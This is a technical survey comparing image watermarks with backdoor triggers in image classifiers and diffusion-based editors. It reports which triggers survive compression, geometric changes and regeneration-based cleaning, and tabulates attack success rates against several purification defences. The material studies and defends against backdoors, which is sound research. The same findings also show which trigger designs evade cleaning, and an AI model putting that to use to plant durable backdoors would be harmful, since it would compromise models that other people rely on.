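The frequency trigger clearly did better, but these conditions still damage it. Converting to greyscale removes a colour trigger completely, and enlarging a crop widens the wave's stripes. If the crop covers half the picture's area, they become 1.4 times as wide, so a watermark detector tuned to the original frequency would have to search for the new one. On ImageNet, the trigger failed more often than it worked. The paper's headline success rate of 99% was on CIFAR-10 and required a stronger trigger at test time.

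Not every trigger that covers the whole image works in this setting. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) found that several invisible triggers designed for training with labels did poorly. It attributes this to their resemblance to the random variations used in training, which the network learns to ignore. These triggers may have survived processing without the network learning them. Watermarking has no equivalent problem, because nobody trains a detector to ignore its own watermark.

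### A colour shift has no position

In Jiang, Li and colleagues' *Color Backdoor* (2023), the trigger adds the same small shift $t$ to the colour of every pixel. If $T$ is an operation that moves pixels, such as a rotation or a crop, then

$$T(x + t) = T(x) + t$$

The colour shift is the same at every pixel, so moving the pixels doesn't affect it. The detector doesn't need to align anything, so synchronisation can't fail. Resizing preserves the shift too, because an average of equally shifted pixels is shifted by the same amount. Black borders added afterwards lack the shift, but the rest of the picture keeps it.

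JPEG should also preserve a uniform shift, which changes only the coefficient for the average in each 8 by 8 block of a channel. That coefficient changes by eight times the shift, so a shift of five brightness levels moves it by 40, or two and a half rounding steps at quality 50.

This carrier suits a backdoor better than a watermark. It holds at most three numbers, one for each colour component, and a blind detector can't distinguish a slight orange tint added as a mark from the natural colour of a sunset. Cox and colleagues left the coefficient for average brightness out of their watermark. A backdoor doesn't need to carry a message and can tolerate some errors, as long as a particular shift in colour makes the attacker's label much more likely.

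Jiang and colleagues compared their trigger with others on CIFAR-10, after either shrinking and padding the test images or compressing them with JPEG at quality 75. "Photo filter" is an earlier trigger that applies an Instagram-style filter.

| Trigger | Untouched | Shrunk and padded | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift | 97.6% | 93.6% | 96.9% |
| Photo filter | 99.1% | 92.6% | 23.2% |
| Refool (imitation reflection) | 92.5% | 93.5% | 44.6% |
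| BadNets (patch) | 100% | 75.2% | 41.6% |
| WaNet (warp) | 96.1% | 57.1% | 13.1% |
| Blend (faint second picture) | 96.0% | 17.3% | 16.7% |

The colour shift behaved as predicted under both shrinking and compression. Like the colour shift, the photo filter changes the whole image and does not depend on position. It survived shrinking almost as well as the colour shift, but not compression, so the network that learned it must have relied on something finer than overall colour. Jiang and colleagues attribute the colour shift's advantage to their search for a shift that the network would learn reliably.

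Altering an image's colours is the obvious way to disrupt a colour trigger, but random shifts do so unreliably. Jiang and colleagues tested a defence that gives each test image its own random colour shift. In 50 trials, the attack's success rate sometimes fell sharply and sometimes stayed high. The defence worked only when the random shift happened to oppose the trigger and cancel it.

With random changes of up to 30% in hue and saturation during training, the attack still succeeded 82% to 97% of the time on CIFAR-10, depending on how the attacker represented colour. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it survived because clean and triggered images still formed two distinct groups after these changes. Brightness may also have helped the attack, because changing hue and saturation largely preserves any part of the trigger that makes the picture lighter or darker.

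### Bending the picture

Warping watermarks, which store a message in slight movements of edges, withstand heavy compression but cannot handle unknown scaling or cropping on their own. WaNet, which smoothly warps the whole image, looks like the same idea applied to a backdoor. Its trigger should therefore survive compression but be less reliable after geometric changes such as scaling or cropping.

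The evidence on compression is contradictory. WaNet was the most durable of the three triggers that Li, Chen and Chen tested with ResNet-18. Its success rate was 72% to 81% across their datasets and codecs. But when Jiang and colleagues compressed only the test images, WaNet's success rate fell to 13.1%, close to chance.

The two studies trained their networks on different images. Li, Chen and Chen compressed the images first, so their networks could learn whatever remained of the warp. The other study used intact images. If its network had learned the positions of edges, as a warping watermark's detector does, compression should have made little difference. Its failure suggests that it had learned something more delicate, perhaps the slight, uneven blur left when software warps an image by mixing neighbouring pixel values. JPEG could easily hide that blur. Li, Chen and Chen also attribute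 WaNet's losses to damaged high frequencies.

A watermark designer decides what the detector measures, but an attacker who only supplies images can't control which feature the network learns. The network may learn to rely on an easier feature than the one the attacker intended.

WaNet did as badly as predicted, or worse, under geometric transformations. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, its success rate averaged 26.1%, compared with 98.2% for FTrojan and 93.5% for Poison Ink. That average appears to cover five conditions, including untouched images. It would be 26% if WaNet worked about 90% of the time on untouched images and did no better than chance after flipping, shrinking, rotating and cropping. Alternatively, the network may never have learned the trigger properly.

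The result is surprising because all three networks had trained on transformed triggers, and that training had rescued FTrojan. The reason may be the problem found in self-supervised learning. Random rotation and resizing move edges slightly and mix neighbouring pixels, as a warp does, so a network trained on them may learn to ignore a small warp. The waves FTrojan adds don't resemble anything that rotation or resizing produces.

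Shrinking and padding alone did less damage in Jiang and colleagues' tests, where WaNet kept 57.1%. They shrank the images by only two pixels and used a different network without this special training, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The published tests of warping watermarks don't show how a watermark would have done, because Pröfrock and colleagues told their detector how each frame had been scaled or cropped.

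### Predictions and results

| Carrier | What watermarking predicts | What happened to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Broad stripes (SIG) | Survive blurring, compression and cropping; rotation defeats a fixed detector | Survived rotation and cropping on CIFAR-10 after training on transformed triggers, less well on ImageNet; compression defeated them in one study |
| Middle and high frequencies (FTrojan) | Compression removes small changes | Near chance on CIFAR-10 with all six codecs; partial survival on traffic signs |
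| Finest checkerboard | Blurring and compression remove it; a coarser pattern lasts longer | Below 1% at JPEG qualities 50 to 85 on CIFAR-10; the coarse version did better, partly because of more poisoned images |
| Repeating colour pattern, training without labels | Cropping leaves part of it, but resizing changes its frequency | Much better than a patch, but only 20–39% on ImageNet |
| Uniform colour shift | Geometry and compression leave it intact; changes of colour can cancel it | At least 93% after shrinking or JPEG; random colour shifts had unpredictable effects |
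| Smooth warp (WaNet) | Survives compression; unknown geometric changes defeat it | 13% to 89% after compression, depending on dataset, network and training; 26.1% on average under transformations |

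## Do neural watermark encoders make durable triggers?

People chose the carriers for the watermarks that those predictions were based on. Since 2018, researchers have also trained neural networks to find carriers, distorting the marked images during training so that the networks learn a signal that survives. Attackers have used the same networks to make triggers, so the same mark can now serve as both a watermark and a trigger.

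These triggers work well on unmodified images, and some survive JPEG compression, but they lose more of their effectiveness than the watermarks do, especially when the image is rotated or cropped. A likely reason is that much of a neural watermark's durability comes from its decoder, which the model under attack doesn't have.

### Training through the distortion

Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, trained two networks together. The encoder takes a cover image and a message and returns a marked image, and the decoder tries to read the message back. Between them is a noise layer, which crops, blurs or otherwise distorts the marked image. If $I$ is the cover image, $\tilde{I}$ the marked one, $M$ the message and $\hat{M}$ the decoder's reading of it, training minimises the average of

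$$\frac{\|M-\hat{M}\|^2}{L} + \lambda_I \frac{\|I-\tilde{I}\|^2}{N} + \lambda_G\, G(\tilde{I})$$

where $L$ is the number of bits and $N$ the number of pixel values. The first term penalises misread bits and the second penalises visible changes. The third, $G$, grows when another network succeeds in telling marked images from unmarked ones. Nothing in the formula specifies where the signal should go.

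Training calculates how a small change to each weight would change the total error, working backwards from the decoder through the noise layer to the encoder. JPEG's rounding interrupts this calculation. With a rounding step of 16, coefficients of 83 and 83.1 both become 80. The small change has no effect on the result, so the encoder gets no information about how to improve.

Zhu and colleagues replaced JPEG during training with two imitations that delete frequency coefficients instead of rounding them. One deletes the high frequencies, keeping 25 of the 64 coefficients in each brightness block and nine in each colour block. The other deletes coefficients at random, most often those JPEG rounds coarsely. When the networks trained without distortion, the decoder read 50% of the bits after real JPEG compression at quality 50, no better than guessing. Training on an imitation raised this to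 85%.

This robustness reduced image quality. The PSNR of the brightness channel was 44.6 decibels when training included no distortions, but about 30 with the imitation JPEG. The networks had apparently learned the old trade-off between robustness and visibility on their own.

HiDDeN's design itself helped the watermark survive cropping. The encoder receives a copy of the whole message at every pixel, and the decoder averages its results over all positions, so decoding doesn't depend on knowing which part of the picture remains. Zhu and colleagues found that the decoder could read the message accurately from a crop of 3.5% of the area, a square of about 24 by 24 pixels. Digimarc, a commercial watermark, failed on all ten images in a milder test that kept 10%, although it did better than HiDDeN against blurring and compression.

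### Printing, photographing and straightening

Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019), in *StegaStamp*, wanted a phone camera to read a hidden web link from a printed photograph. They added changes of perspective, blur, colour shifts and noise to the training, along with another substitute for JPEG's rounding. If $x$ is a coefficient divided by its rounding step, the substitute is

$$q(x) = \begin{cases} x^3 & |x| < 0.5 \\ x & |x| \geq 0.5 \end{cases}$$

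A value of 0.3, which JPEG would round to zero, becomes 0.027. That is nearly zero, but it still changes with $x$, so training can continue.

The researchers printed or displayed marked images on six devices and photographed them with three cameras. Over 1,890 photographs, the decoder read 98.7% of the bits on average. Tests with a consumer printer and a phone showed how much this depended on training:

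| Distortions used in training | Bits read correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Noise, colour changes and JPEG | 51% |
| Changes of perspective and blur | 89% |
| All of these | 99% |

Training on perspective and blur also helped against JPEG, perhaps because blur removes high frequencies too.

StegaStamp handles synchronisation partly outside its encoder, so an attacker who takes only the encoder loses that part of the system. In these tests, Tancik and colleagues cropped and straightened each photograph by hand before decoding. In ordinary use, a separate network finds and straightens the picture, and they reported that this network limited performance more than the decoder did. The decoder also contains a component that corrects small remaining perspective errors.

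Some distortions that don't involve rounding still take too much computation to include in training. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, faced this problem with AI image editors, which change a picture over many steps. They added test patterns at low, middle and high frequencies and found that the editors mostly removed the middle and high ones, as blurring does. They therefore trained with blur as a substitute for editing. In a simple version of their system, this raised the share of watermarks detected after editing with InstructPix2Pix, a model that follows written instructions, from 64% to 81%. It also lowered PSNR from 38.2 to 35.9 decibels.

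The full system, VINE, recovers the lost quality by building the encoder from an image generator. Its base version's watermark remained detectable in 96% of the edited images at an image quality of 40.5 decibels, compared with 94% at only 29.7 decibels for StegaStamp.

### What still limits neural watermarks

TrustMark is one of the few neural watermarks in practical use. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, by Bistroń and Piotrowski, describes it as deployed to record where images come from. It carries 100 bits at about 41 decibels. Lu and colleagues detected it in 78% of images edited with InstructPix2Pix, but in only 43% of images edited with UltraEdit. The SyncSeal tests showed that its decoder can't read an image rotated by 30 degrees without help.

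Research systems have gone further. *ONRW* (2026) reports that its diffusion-based watermark kept more than 95% of its bits on average after common crops, rotations, resizing, JPEG compression and brightness changes. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) presents a watermark that can be read when only a tenth of the image carries it. ChunkySeal has a much larger payload, but its reported robustness covers a narrower range of edits, with rotations of up to 10 degrees and crops that keep at least 77% of the area.

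Bistroń and Piotrowski studied what causes the remaining failures. Their test system gives each bit its own square block, and its encoder was trained without distorted images, so its error rates are much higher than those of the best watermarks, but it is still useful for separating causes. Halving the brightness and cropping to half the area changed the pixels by the same amount (a PSNR of about 12 decibels), but the decoder misread 0.01% of the bits after the brightness change and 49% after the crop.

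They then kept the encoder fixed and trained the decoder further on distorted images. The results depended on the distortion:

| Test | Bits misread before further training | Bits misread afterwards | Further training on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 48.9% | 7.5% | Blur, colour changes and partial inversion of brightness |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 22.1% | 21.8% | Rotation, scaling and perspective |
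| JPEG, quality 75 | 28.8% | 39.5% | Real JPEG, with the blur and colour changes |

The decoder can be trained on real JPEG images here because no gradients have to pass back through the compression to the encoder, but this training made it worse at reading them. Bistroń and Piotrowski conclude that the encoder must learn to protect the message, because a decoder can't recover information that compression has removed. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original decoder misread fewer bits, so the further training failed to use some information that had survived. They suggest that examples the decoder couldn't learn from disrupted its training on the others. They tested only one decoder design.

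A third limit is that the mark can't always be strengthened after training. With 64 bits, it could be made up to 1.5 times stronger, which lowered the error at JPEG quality 75 from 28.8% to 24.6%. With 16,384 bits, any change to the strength made the message harder to read, even in undistorted images. A stronger mark pushes some pixels past the brightest or darkest permitted value, which cuts off part of the signal.

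An attacker who uses an already trained watermark encoder creates a similar arrangement. The encoder is fixed, and the model under attack acts as a new decoder that must learn to read the mark from the images it receives. The blur result suggests that such a model could learn to read a distorted mark, but the other two results suggest that it might not. One difference favours the attacker, since encoders such as StegaStamp's have at least been trained on distortions.

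### A different trigger for every image

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced ISSBA, the first prominent attack of this kind. ISSBA uses StegaStamp's design to hide the same short text in every poisoned image. The trigger differs from image to image because the encoder adapts its changes to each one.

On 200 classes from ImageNet, the attack success rate was 99.5%, and clean accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 85.5%. An encoder trained on faces worked almost as well on these pictures as one trained on ImageNet. The trigger also worked on pictures unlike those in the training set, including images of random noise. The classifier had therefore learned something general about the encoder's marks. (These marks were not faint. The PSNR of 27.2 decibels means a typical change of about 11 brightness levels.)

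The model had probably not learned the message itself. When Li and colleagues added the trigger made for one image to another, the success rate fell sharply to 23.3% on ImageNet, but it was still 98.1% on photographs of faces. They suggest that faces have similar features, so a trigger made for one suits another. They had also aligned the faces beforehand, which would put corresponding parts of the marks in the same places.

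The main experiments didn't include compression, rotation or cropping, so they can't show whether StegaStamp's durability carries over. They did include one relevant test, a defence called STRIP, which lays other pictures over a suspicious image. A conventional trigger keeps producing the attacker's label under the overlays, and this unusual consistency exposes it. Predictions for ISSBA images varied more, which helped them escape detection, so the trigger apparently benefited from being less durable in this test.

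### Three watermarks in an image editor

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the transfer more directly in *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*. They trained InstructPix2Pix to edit unmarked pictures normally but return one particular picture whenever the input carried a watermark. They presented this partly as a way for image owners to prevent unauthorised edits.

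Chen and colleagues compared StegaStamp, VINE and RoSteALS. According to *Stable Messenger* (2023), RoSteALS hides its message in the internal representation of a pretrained image-compression network, which preserves image quality better than StegaStamp but recovers the message less accurately. The table shows how often each watermark produced the attacker's picture, how often an unmarked image did so, and the PSNR that Chen and colleagues measured.

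| Watermark | Attack success rate | False activations | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 95.6% | 0.0% | 31.9 dB |
| RoSteALS | 89.4% | 0.3% | 28.4 dB |
| VINE | 55.2% | 11.4% | 37.9 dB |

VINE, the least visible, was clearly the worst trigger. Yet as a watermark it survives editing by InstructPix2Pix slightly better than StegaStamp does. Evidently, a mark can remain readable after editing without being easy for the editor to learn to recognise. Lu and colleagues had trained one version of VINE to survive InstructPix2Pix edits, which is a different aim from changing what the model does.

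Different messages could also produce different pictures, and the success rate stayed stable as Chen and colleagues added more message-picture pairs. The trigger can therefore carry more than one bit, like the watermark it comes from.

### The same distortions, read by two detectors

Chen and colleagues then distorted the marked images before giving them to the editor. They took the distortions from *WAVES* (2024), a watermarking benchmark in which An, Ding and colleagues had tested StegaStamp with its own decoder. The first two columns of figures below are attack success rates. The last is the share of StegaStamp watermarks detected in *WAVES*, averaged over several strengths of each distortion, with false alarms limited to one in 1,000.

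| Distortion | StegaStamp trigger | RoSteALS trigger | StegaStamp watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing part of the image | 92.6% | 90.6% | 100% |
| JPEG | 85.1% | 87.3% | 99.8% |
| Noise | 81.6% | 61.8% | 100% |
| Brightness | 77.7% | 75.5% | 99.8% |
| Contrast | 68.1% | 75.6% | 99.8% |
| Blur | 20.1% | 18.6% | 41.4% |
| Cropping and resizing | 19.7% | 3.2% | 54.0% |
| Rotation | 1.9% | 0.6% | 35.7% |

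Blur, cropping and rotation do the most damage to both the watermark and the trigger. The other five distortions leave the watermark almost untouched and the trigger mostly working. StegaStamp's performance as a watermark therefore predicts fairly well which distortions disable it as a trigger.

The StegaStamp trigger succeeded 92.6% of the time after erasing and 19.7% of the time after cropping. This difference fits the earlier distinction between region removal and desynchronisation, although the two distortions may also have differed in strength.

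The prediction was wrong about how much survives. The trigger did worse than the watermark under every distortion, and the figures after rotation were 1.9% against 35.7%. Changing the contrast hardly affected the watermark but stopped almost a third of the triggers from working.

Part of the gap comes from different definitions of success. The watermark detector needs only about 66 matching bits in a 100-bit message to keep false alarms below one in 1,000, so it can misread a third of the message and still succeed. The editor has to produce an entire picture that closely matches the attacker's. Chen and colleagues also trained their own StegaStamp and used smaller images, so the two sets of figures come from different marks.

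The rest of the gap probably comes from training. StegaStamp's decoder learned from distorted images, whereas Chen and colleagues describe no such distortions in the editor's training. In the 2020 experiments on patches, a trigger became far more durable once the classifier had trained on transformed versions of it. The same kind of training also helped Poison Ink, even though its hiding network had already trained on distortions. The published image-editing tests don't include distorted marks in the training set. Adding them would show how much of the watermark's durability a new model can recover.

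After JPEG compression, 8.3% of unmarked images also activated the StegaStamp backdoor, compared with none without distortions. The editor may have learned to respond to something in the mark that resembles compression artifacts. If so, part of the 85.1% success rate after JPEG may not depend on the watermark surviving.

### How far the mark moves the image

InstructPix2Pix doesn't work on pixels directly. A network called an autoencoder first compresses the picture into a smaller array of numbers, its latent representation, and the editing takes place there. Chen and colleagues proposed that a watermark makes a good trigger if it changes this representation a lot. For an image $x_i$, its marked version $x_{w,i}$ and the compressing network $\mathcal{E}$, they measured the distance

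$$r_i = \|\mathcal{E}(x_{w,i}) - \mathcal{E}(x_i)\|_2$$

StegaStamp had the largest distances and was the most successful trigger. The size of the pixel changes can't explain the ranking, because RoSteALS had about 2.2 times StegaStamp's squared pixel error but was a weaker trigger. A change that the autoencoder discards can't help the editor recognise a trigger, however large it is in the original picture.

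Still, three watermarks are too few to establish a rule, and they differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues trained StegaStamp themselves but used pretrained versions of the other two, and limited memory forced them to train the VINE editor on smaller batches of images.

Distance also leaves out consistency. Suppose the mark changes the representation of image $i$ by $d_i = c + e_i$, where $c$ is the average change over all images and $e_i$ is the part peculiar to that image. Averaging over the images gives

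$$\overline{\|d_i\|^2} = \|c\|^2 + \overline{\|e_i\|^2}$$

A watermark with a common part of size 4 and an individual part of size 3 has the same root-mean-square distance, 5, as one with the sizes reversed. The first should be easier to learn, because more of its change is the same in every picture. Measuring $c$ separately would be a simple test of this.

The training objective also mattered. When the editor was trained only with its normal objective, predicting noise added to the representation, the success rates were 62.4% for StegaStamp and 34.2% for RoSteALS. Chen and colleagues also tried penalising only the pixel differences between the editor's output and the intended picture, which was the attacker's picture for marked images and the correct edit for unmarked ones. This raised the rates to 95.8% and 95.2% but made the editor worse at ordinary edits. The watermarks' distances hadn't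 changed. RoSteALS also caught up when the training set contained more poisoned images. A large distance may therefore make a trigger quicker to learn without determining how well the trigger can eventually work.

Chen and colleagues measured the distances on undistorted images, so the account explains little about preprocessing. StegaStamp had the advantage in those measurements, but RoSteALS did slightly better after JPEG compression and contrast changes. To explain why a trigger survives, one would need to know whether a rotated or compressed mark still moves the representation in the direction the editor learned.

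### Marks that pass into generated images

A generative model can also learn a watermark from its training data and reproduce it in new pictures. *WAVES* lists this as an established way to mark AI-generated images, citing a 2021 method by Yu and colleagues that trains the whole generator on watermarked images. The method is closely connected with triggers, and Chen and colleagues used its training strategy for their own StegaStamp.

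If every training picture carries the mark, the generator only has to learn to imitate those pictures, whereas a backdoored model has to learn a separate response to a particular input. Preprocessing could still interfere. In the earlier experiments on copied image-processing networks, a fixed watermark didn't pass to the copy when random rotations and crops put it in a different place in each training picture.

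A related method, Stable Signature, changes only the last part of the generator, which turns the latent representation into pixels. In the benchmark, its marks were detectable in 99.5% of images after cropping and resizing, 79.3% after JPEG compression and 59.4% after rotation, but in none after blurring. StegaStamp did much better against blur and JPEG but worse against cropping and rotation. In internal tests, the benchmark's creators found that training Stable Signature's decoder on blurred and rotated images made it more robust to both but slightly reduced image quality.

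## Can stronger cleaning remove triggers as it removes watermarks?

A generative model can also clean an image by producing a new version with the same content, which often lacks the original's invisible watermark. Regeneration also removes many backdoor triggers, including some that withstand compression or resizing. However, some triggers survive, and regeneration can destroy detail that the downstream model needs. It also takes far more computing time than these simpler methods.

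### Redrawing an image instead of compressing it

JPEG compression keeps the decoded picture close to the original, so a strong enough hidden signal survives. A common regeneration method instead adds random noise to the image, or to a compact representation of it, and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. The noise hides fine differences, and the model fills in detail typical of its training images. A redrawn brick wall still has bricks, but the grain in each brick may change, so a watermark stored in the grain would probably be lost.

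*What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* describes regeneration as replacing the carrier, whereas compression weakens the signal and rotation displaces it. Regeneration also becomes more effective as generative models improve, while compression at a given JPEG setting stays the same strength.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, proved a limit on what any detector can find after regeneration. Let $\Delta$ be the total size of the watermark, meaning the square root of its squared changes summed over all pixels. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the added noise, and let $L$ measure how much the compact representation magnifies or shrinks the watermark. If a detector raises false alarms at a rate $\varepsilon_1$, the share of watermarks it misses, $\varepsilon_2$, satisfies

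$$\varepsilon_2 \geq \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon_1) - \frac{L\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $L\Delta/\sigma$ is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, every possible detector misses at least 91% of the watermarks. The generative model receives only the noisy version, so it can't restore evidence that the noise has hidden.

The guarantee can require a lot of noise. If a mark adds $+a$ or $-a$ to each of $n$ pixels and the noise is added directly to the pixels, $\Delta/\sigma$ equals $(a/\sigma)\sqrt{n}$, the same ratio as for the correlation detector described earlier. Even a faint mark can reach a ratio of 10 if it covers enough pixels, and at that ratio the theorem still allows almost perfect detection. But real detectors are usually weaker than the best possible one, and a decoder that Zhao and colleagues tested performed below the theorem's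 limit.

They also proved that the watermark barely affects the quality of the restored image. If a model can restore a noisy copy of the unmarked original, it can restore a noisy copy of the marked image nearly as well.

In one set of experiments, regeneration made at least 98% of the marks from three watermarking methods undetectable. StegaStamp's marks stayed detectable until regeneration used substantial noise, partly because they alter the image more. Its PSNR on photographs was 28.5 decibels, compared with 39 to 42 for the other three methods.

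### Detection rates after regeneration

The theorem is useful only when the watermark's total change to the image is limited. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggested watermarks that slightly alter the visible content, such as Tree-Ring. It places a pattern in the random noise that a diffusion model turns into a picture. Tree-Ring had resisted their attack but did less well in *WAVES*, the 2024 benchmark. The table gives the share of watermarks detected in that benchmark, averaged over several attack strengths, with false alarms limited to one in 1,000. The last column combines several measures of lost image quality, and higher values are worse.

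| Processing | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp | Quality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 92.9% | 79.3% | 99.8% | 0.26–0.28 |
| Regeneration by an autoencoder | 83.2% | 51.6% | 100% | 0.34–0.35 |
| Regeneration by a diffusion model | 61.2% | 0.1% | 94.3% | 0.30–0.33 |
| Four diffusion regenerations in a row | 44.3% | 0.0% | 90.9% | 0.44–0.48 |

Regenerating an image once with a diffusion model reduced its quality only slightly more than JPEG compression did, but removed nearly every Stable Signature watermark. Only the specially trained last part of the original generator adds that watermark, and regeneration redraws the image with a different model.

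Newer generative models damage watermarks more. In the 2026 benchmark by Abud and colleagues, after regeneration with the FLUX image generator, the decoders for most watermarks added to existing images were little more accurate than guessing. Gaussian Shading and MaXsive survived much better, but they can't be used on existing photographs because they embed the watermark while a diffusion model generates the image.

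The regenerated images also received some of the highest scores in the benchmark on quality measures that don't use the original, although comparison with the originals showed considerable changes. A viewer who has only the regenerated image may therefore notice nothing wrong.

Using larger images did little to protect watermarks from regeneration. Abud and colleagues compared images of 299 by 299 pixels with images of 2040 by 1300. After JPEG compression at quality 50, an average of 20% of bits were misread in the small images and 7% in the large ones. After regeneration, the averages were 37% and 31%. Random guessing would give 50%.

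### Cleaning a poisoned dataset

Researchers had already used the same operation, called purification, as a defence. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) added noise to images and then removed it to protect classifiers from tiny changes designed to cause errors. Its method, DiffPure, was fairly weak against watermarks in tests by Abud and colleagues, so success against one kind of hidden signal doesn't guarantee success against another.

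The limit Zhao and colleagues proved should also apply to triggers, since a trigger is a change of some size $\Delta$ and the backdoored classifier is its detector. If $L\Delta/\sigma$ is 1 and the classifier gives the attacker's label to 1% of regenerated clean images, it can give that label to at most about 9% of regenerated triggered ones. *ECLIPSE* (2024) proves a related result for poisoned images intended to lower a model's overall accuracy. Enough random noise largely masks any such poison, but some kinds need more noise than others.

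Cleaning the pixels doesn't correct the label. A poisoned picture of a bird labelled "aeroplane" becomes a clean picture of a bird that is still labelled "aeroplane". Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *DataElixir*, designed a defence that deals with both problems:

1. It trains a classifier on the poisoned data.
2. It regenerates each training image several times and records the classifier's predictions along the way.
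3. It looks for images whose prediction changes or disagrees with their label. Once the trigger has gone, the prediction usually changes from the attacker's label to the true one, whereas an ordinary image normally keeps its label.
4. It works out which label the attacker chose, then replaces the suspicious images with that label by cleaned versions and corrects their labels.

The table shows the results on a dataset of faces.

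| Trigger | Attack success before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.8% | 0.8% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Blended pattern | 99.3% | 0.2% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 94.1% | 0.5% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| FTrojan (middle and high frequencies) | 93.4% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 94.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate after cleaning was 1.5% over eight attacks, with a clean accuracy of 93.4%. The low-frequency trigger had the highest success rate on both CIFAR-10 (4.6%) and Tiny ImageNet (2.1%). Watermarking research would predict this result, but the differences are too small to matter much in practice.

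### Which triggers survive at test time

Someone who uses a model that others trained can't clean its training data, but can clean each image before giving it to the model. This leaves the backdoor in the weights, so the defence has to work every time.

Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) compared several such defences with their own, *SemPurify*. SemPurify first records what the image shows as a list of tags and numerical features. It then damages the image, for example by blurring it, and restores it with a diffusion model guided by the tags and features. ZIP also damages and restores the image, but without that guidance. SampDetox adds noise and then removes it, using stronger noise in suspicious areas. Yu and colleagues used DataElixir only on test images, without its retraining stage.

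If triggers behave like watermarks, those that resemble image content or consist of broad shapes should survive cleaning better than fine random patterns. The table gives attack success rates on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, at 256 by 256 pixels. The noise and cartoon triggers both cover the whole image.

| Trigger | No defence | ZIP | SemPurify | DataElixir | SampDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
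| Patch | 97.1% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Patch, trained on transformed triggers | 69.1% | 7.7% | 7.3% | 46.2% | 31.1% |
| Random noise | 99.8% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| Faint cartoon | 84.4% | 15.8% | 6.1% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 99.2% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 26.7% | 16.2% |
| *Average clean accuracy* | 86.2% | 81.3% | 83.7% | 86.3% | 85.7% |

The prediction holds for ZIP and SemPurify. Blurring averages away random noise but leaves the broad shapes of a cartoon, so more of the cartoon reaches the restoration stage. The prediction is badly wrong for DataElixir and SampDetox, where the noise trigger still worked almost every time and the cartoon trigger had almost no effect.

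Yu and colleagues note that DataElixir changes only the images it identifies as poisoned. SampDetox left visible noise in the example shown. Image size may also matter, because both defences had reduced the same kind of trigger to 1% or less on CIFAR-10. A 256-by-256 image has 64 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so a pattern of the same strength per pixel has eight times the total size $\Delta$ and needs more noise to hide it. But image size can't explain why the cartoon disappeared, since it covered the whole image too.

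The comparison doesn't isolate frequency either, because the random noise was blended in at 20% strength and the cartoon at 10%. Across the table's three datasets and four defences, the cartoon survived better than the noise in eight of twelve comparisons, some by tiny margins. The prediction is therefore reasonable for cleaning that includes a blur, but it isn't a general rule.

Training made a clearer difference. When the classifier had been trained on transformed versions of the trigger, the patch still worked in 46% of images after cleaning with DataElixir and 31% after SampDetox, compared with about 1% for an ordinary patch of the same size. A classifier that has learned many versions of a patch may still recognise what remains after cleaning.

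Defences that repair only suspicious areas can miss triggers that aren't concentrated in a particular area. BDMAE, for example, finds suspicious areas and fills them in with an autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, it cut the patch trigger's success rate from 100% to 0.7%, but the cartoon trigger still succeeded 97% of the time.

Other studies support the prediction for triggers that belong to an image's content. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) found that passing images through an autoencoder almost completely disabled its frequency triggers. In contrast, *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) reports that an autoencoder helped only slightly against its triggers, which alter an attribute of the pictured content. It attributes this to the triggers' large size and their variation from image to image.

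Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, put the trigger in the latent representation from which a diffusion model generates training images. They report that the attack was highly robust against current defences. Because a diffusion model generated these images with the trigger included, a diffusion model used for cleaning might preserve the trigger's traces as normal detail. The images also keep their correct labels, so a defence such as DataElixir would have fewer label changes to detect.

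### Lost detail and computing time

A purifier can misidentify useful detail as a trigger or redraw it incorrectly. This can greatly reduce accuracy on traffic signs, since a small symbol may be all that distinguishes two of them. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, average clean accuracy on traffic signs was 98.1% without a defence, 90.8% with SemPurify, 81.3% with ZIP and 51.9% with SampDetox.

DataElixir worked against the cartoon, but it also heavily distorted the images. After cleaning, their average PSNR was 9.0 decibels, which means a typical change of about 90 brightness levels out of 255. The classifier still recognised about 74% of them, but they would be of little use for anything that depends on detail.

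Models that produce images are harder to protect than classifiers. Yu and colleagues tested a backdoored model that enlarges photographs and restores their detail. Without cleaning, the similarity between its output and the correct picture was 0.89, where 1 means identical. SemPurify lowered it to 0.78, and the other defences lowered it to between 0.54 and 0.69.

*ODPure* (2026) describes the same conflict for object detection models, where existing purification is either too weak to disable the trigger or strong enough to destroy fine features. In its tests, defocus blur sharply reduced the success of a chessboard trigger, while changing the contrast made almost no difference.

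Computing time is a more basic obstacle for large datasets. Yu and colleagues timed each defence on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, using images of 256 by 256 pixels. The last column scales their times up to a billion images, ignoring any savings from processing images in batches.

| Defence | Seconds per image | Processor time for a billion images |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink and pad | 0.005 | 54 days |
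| BDMAE | 0.21 | 7 years |
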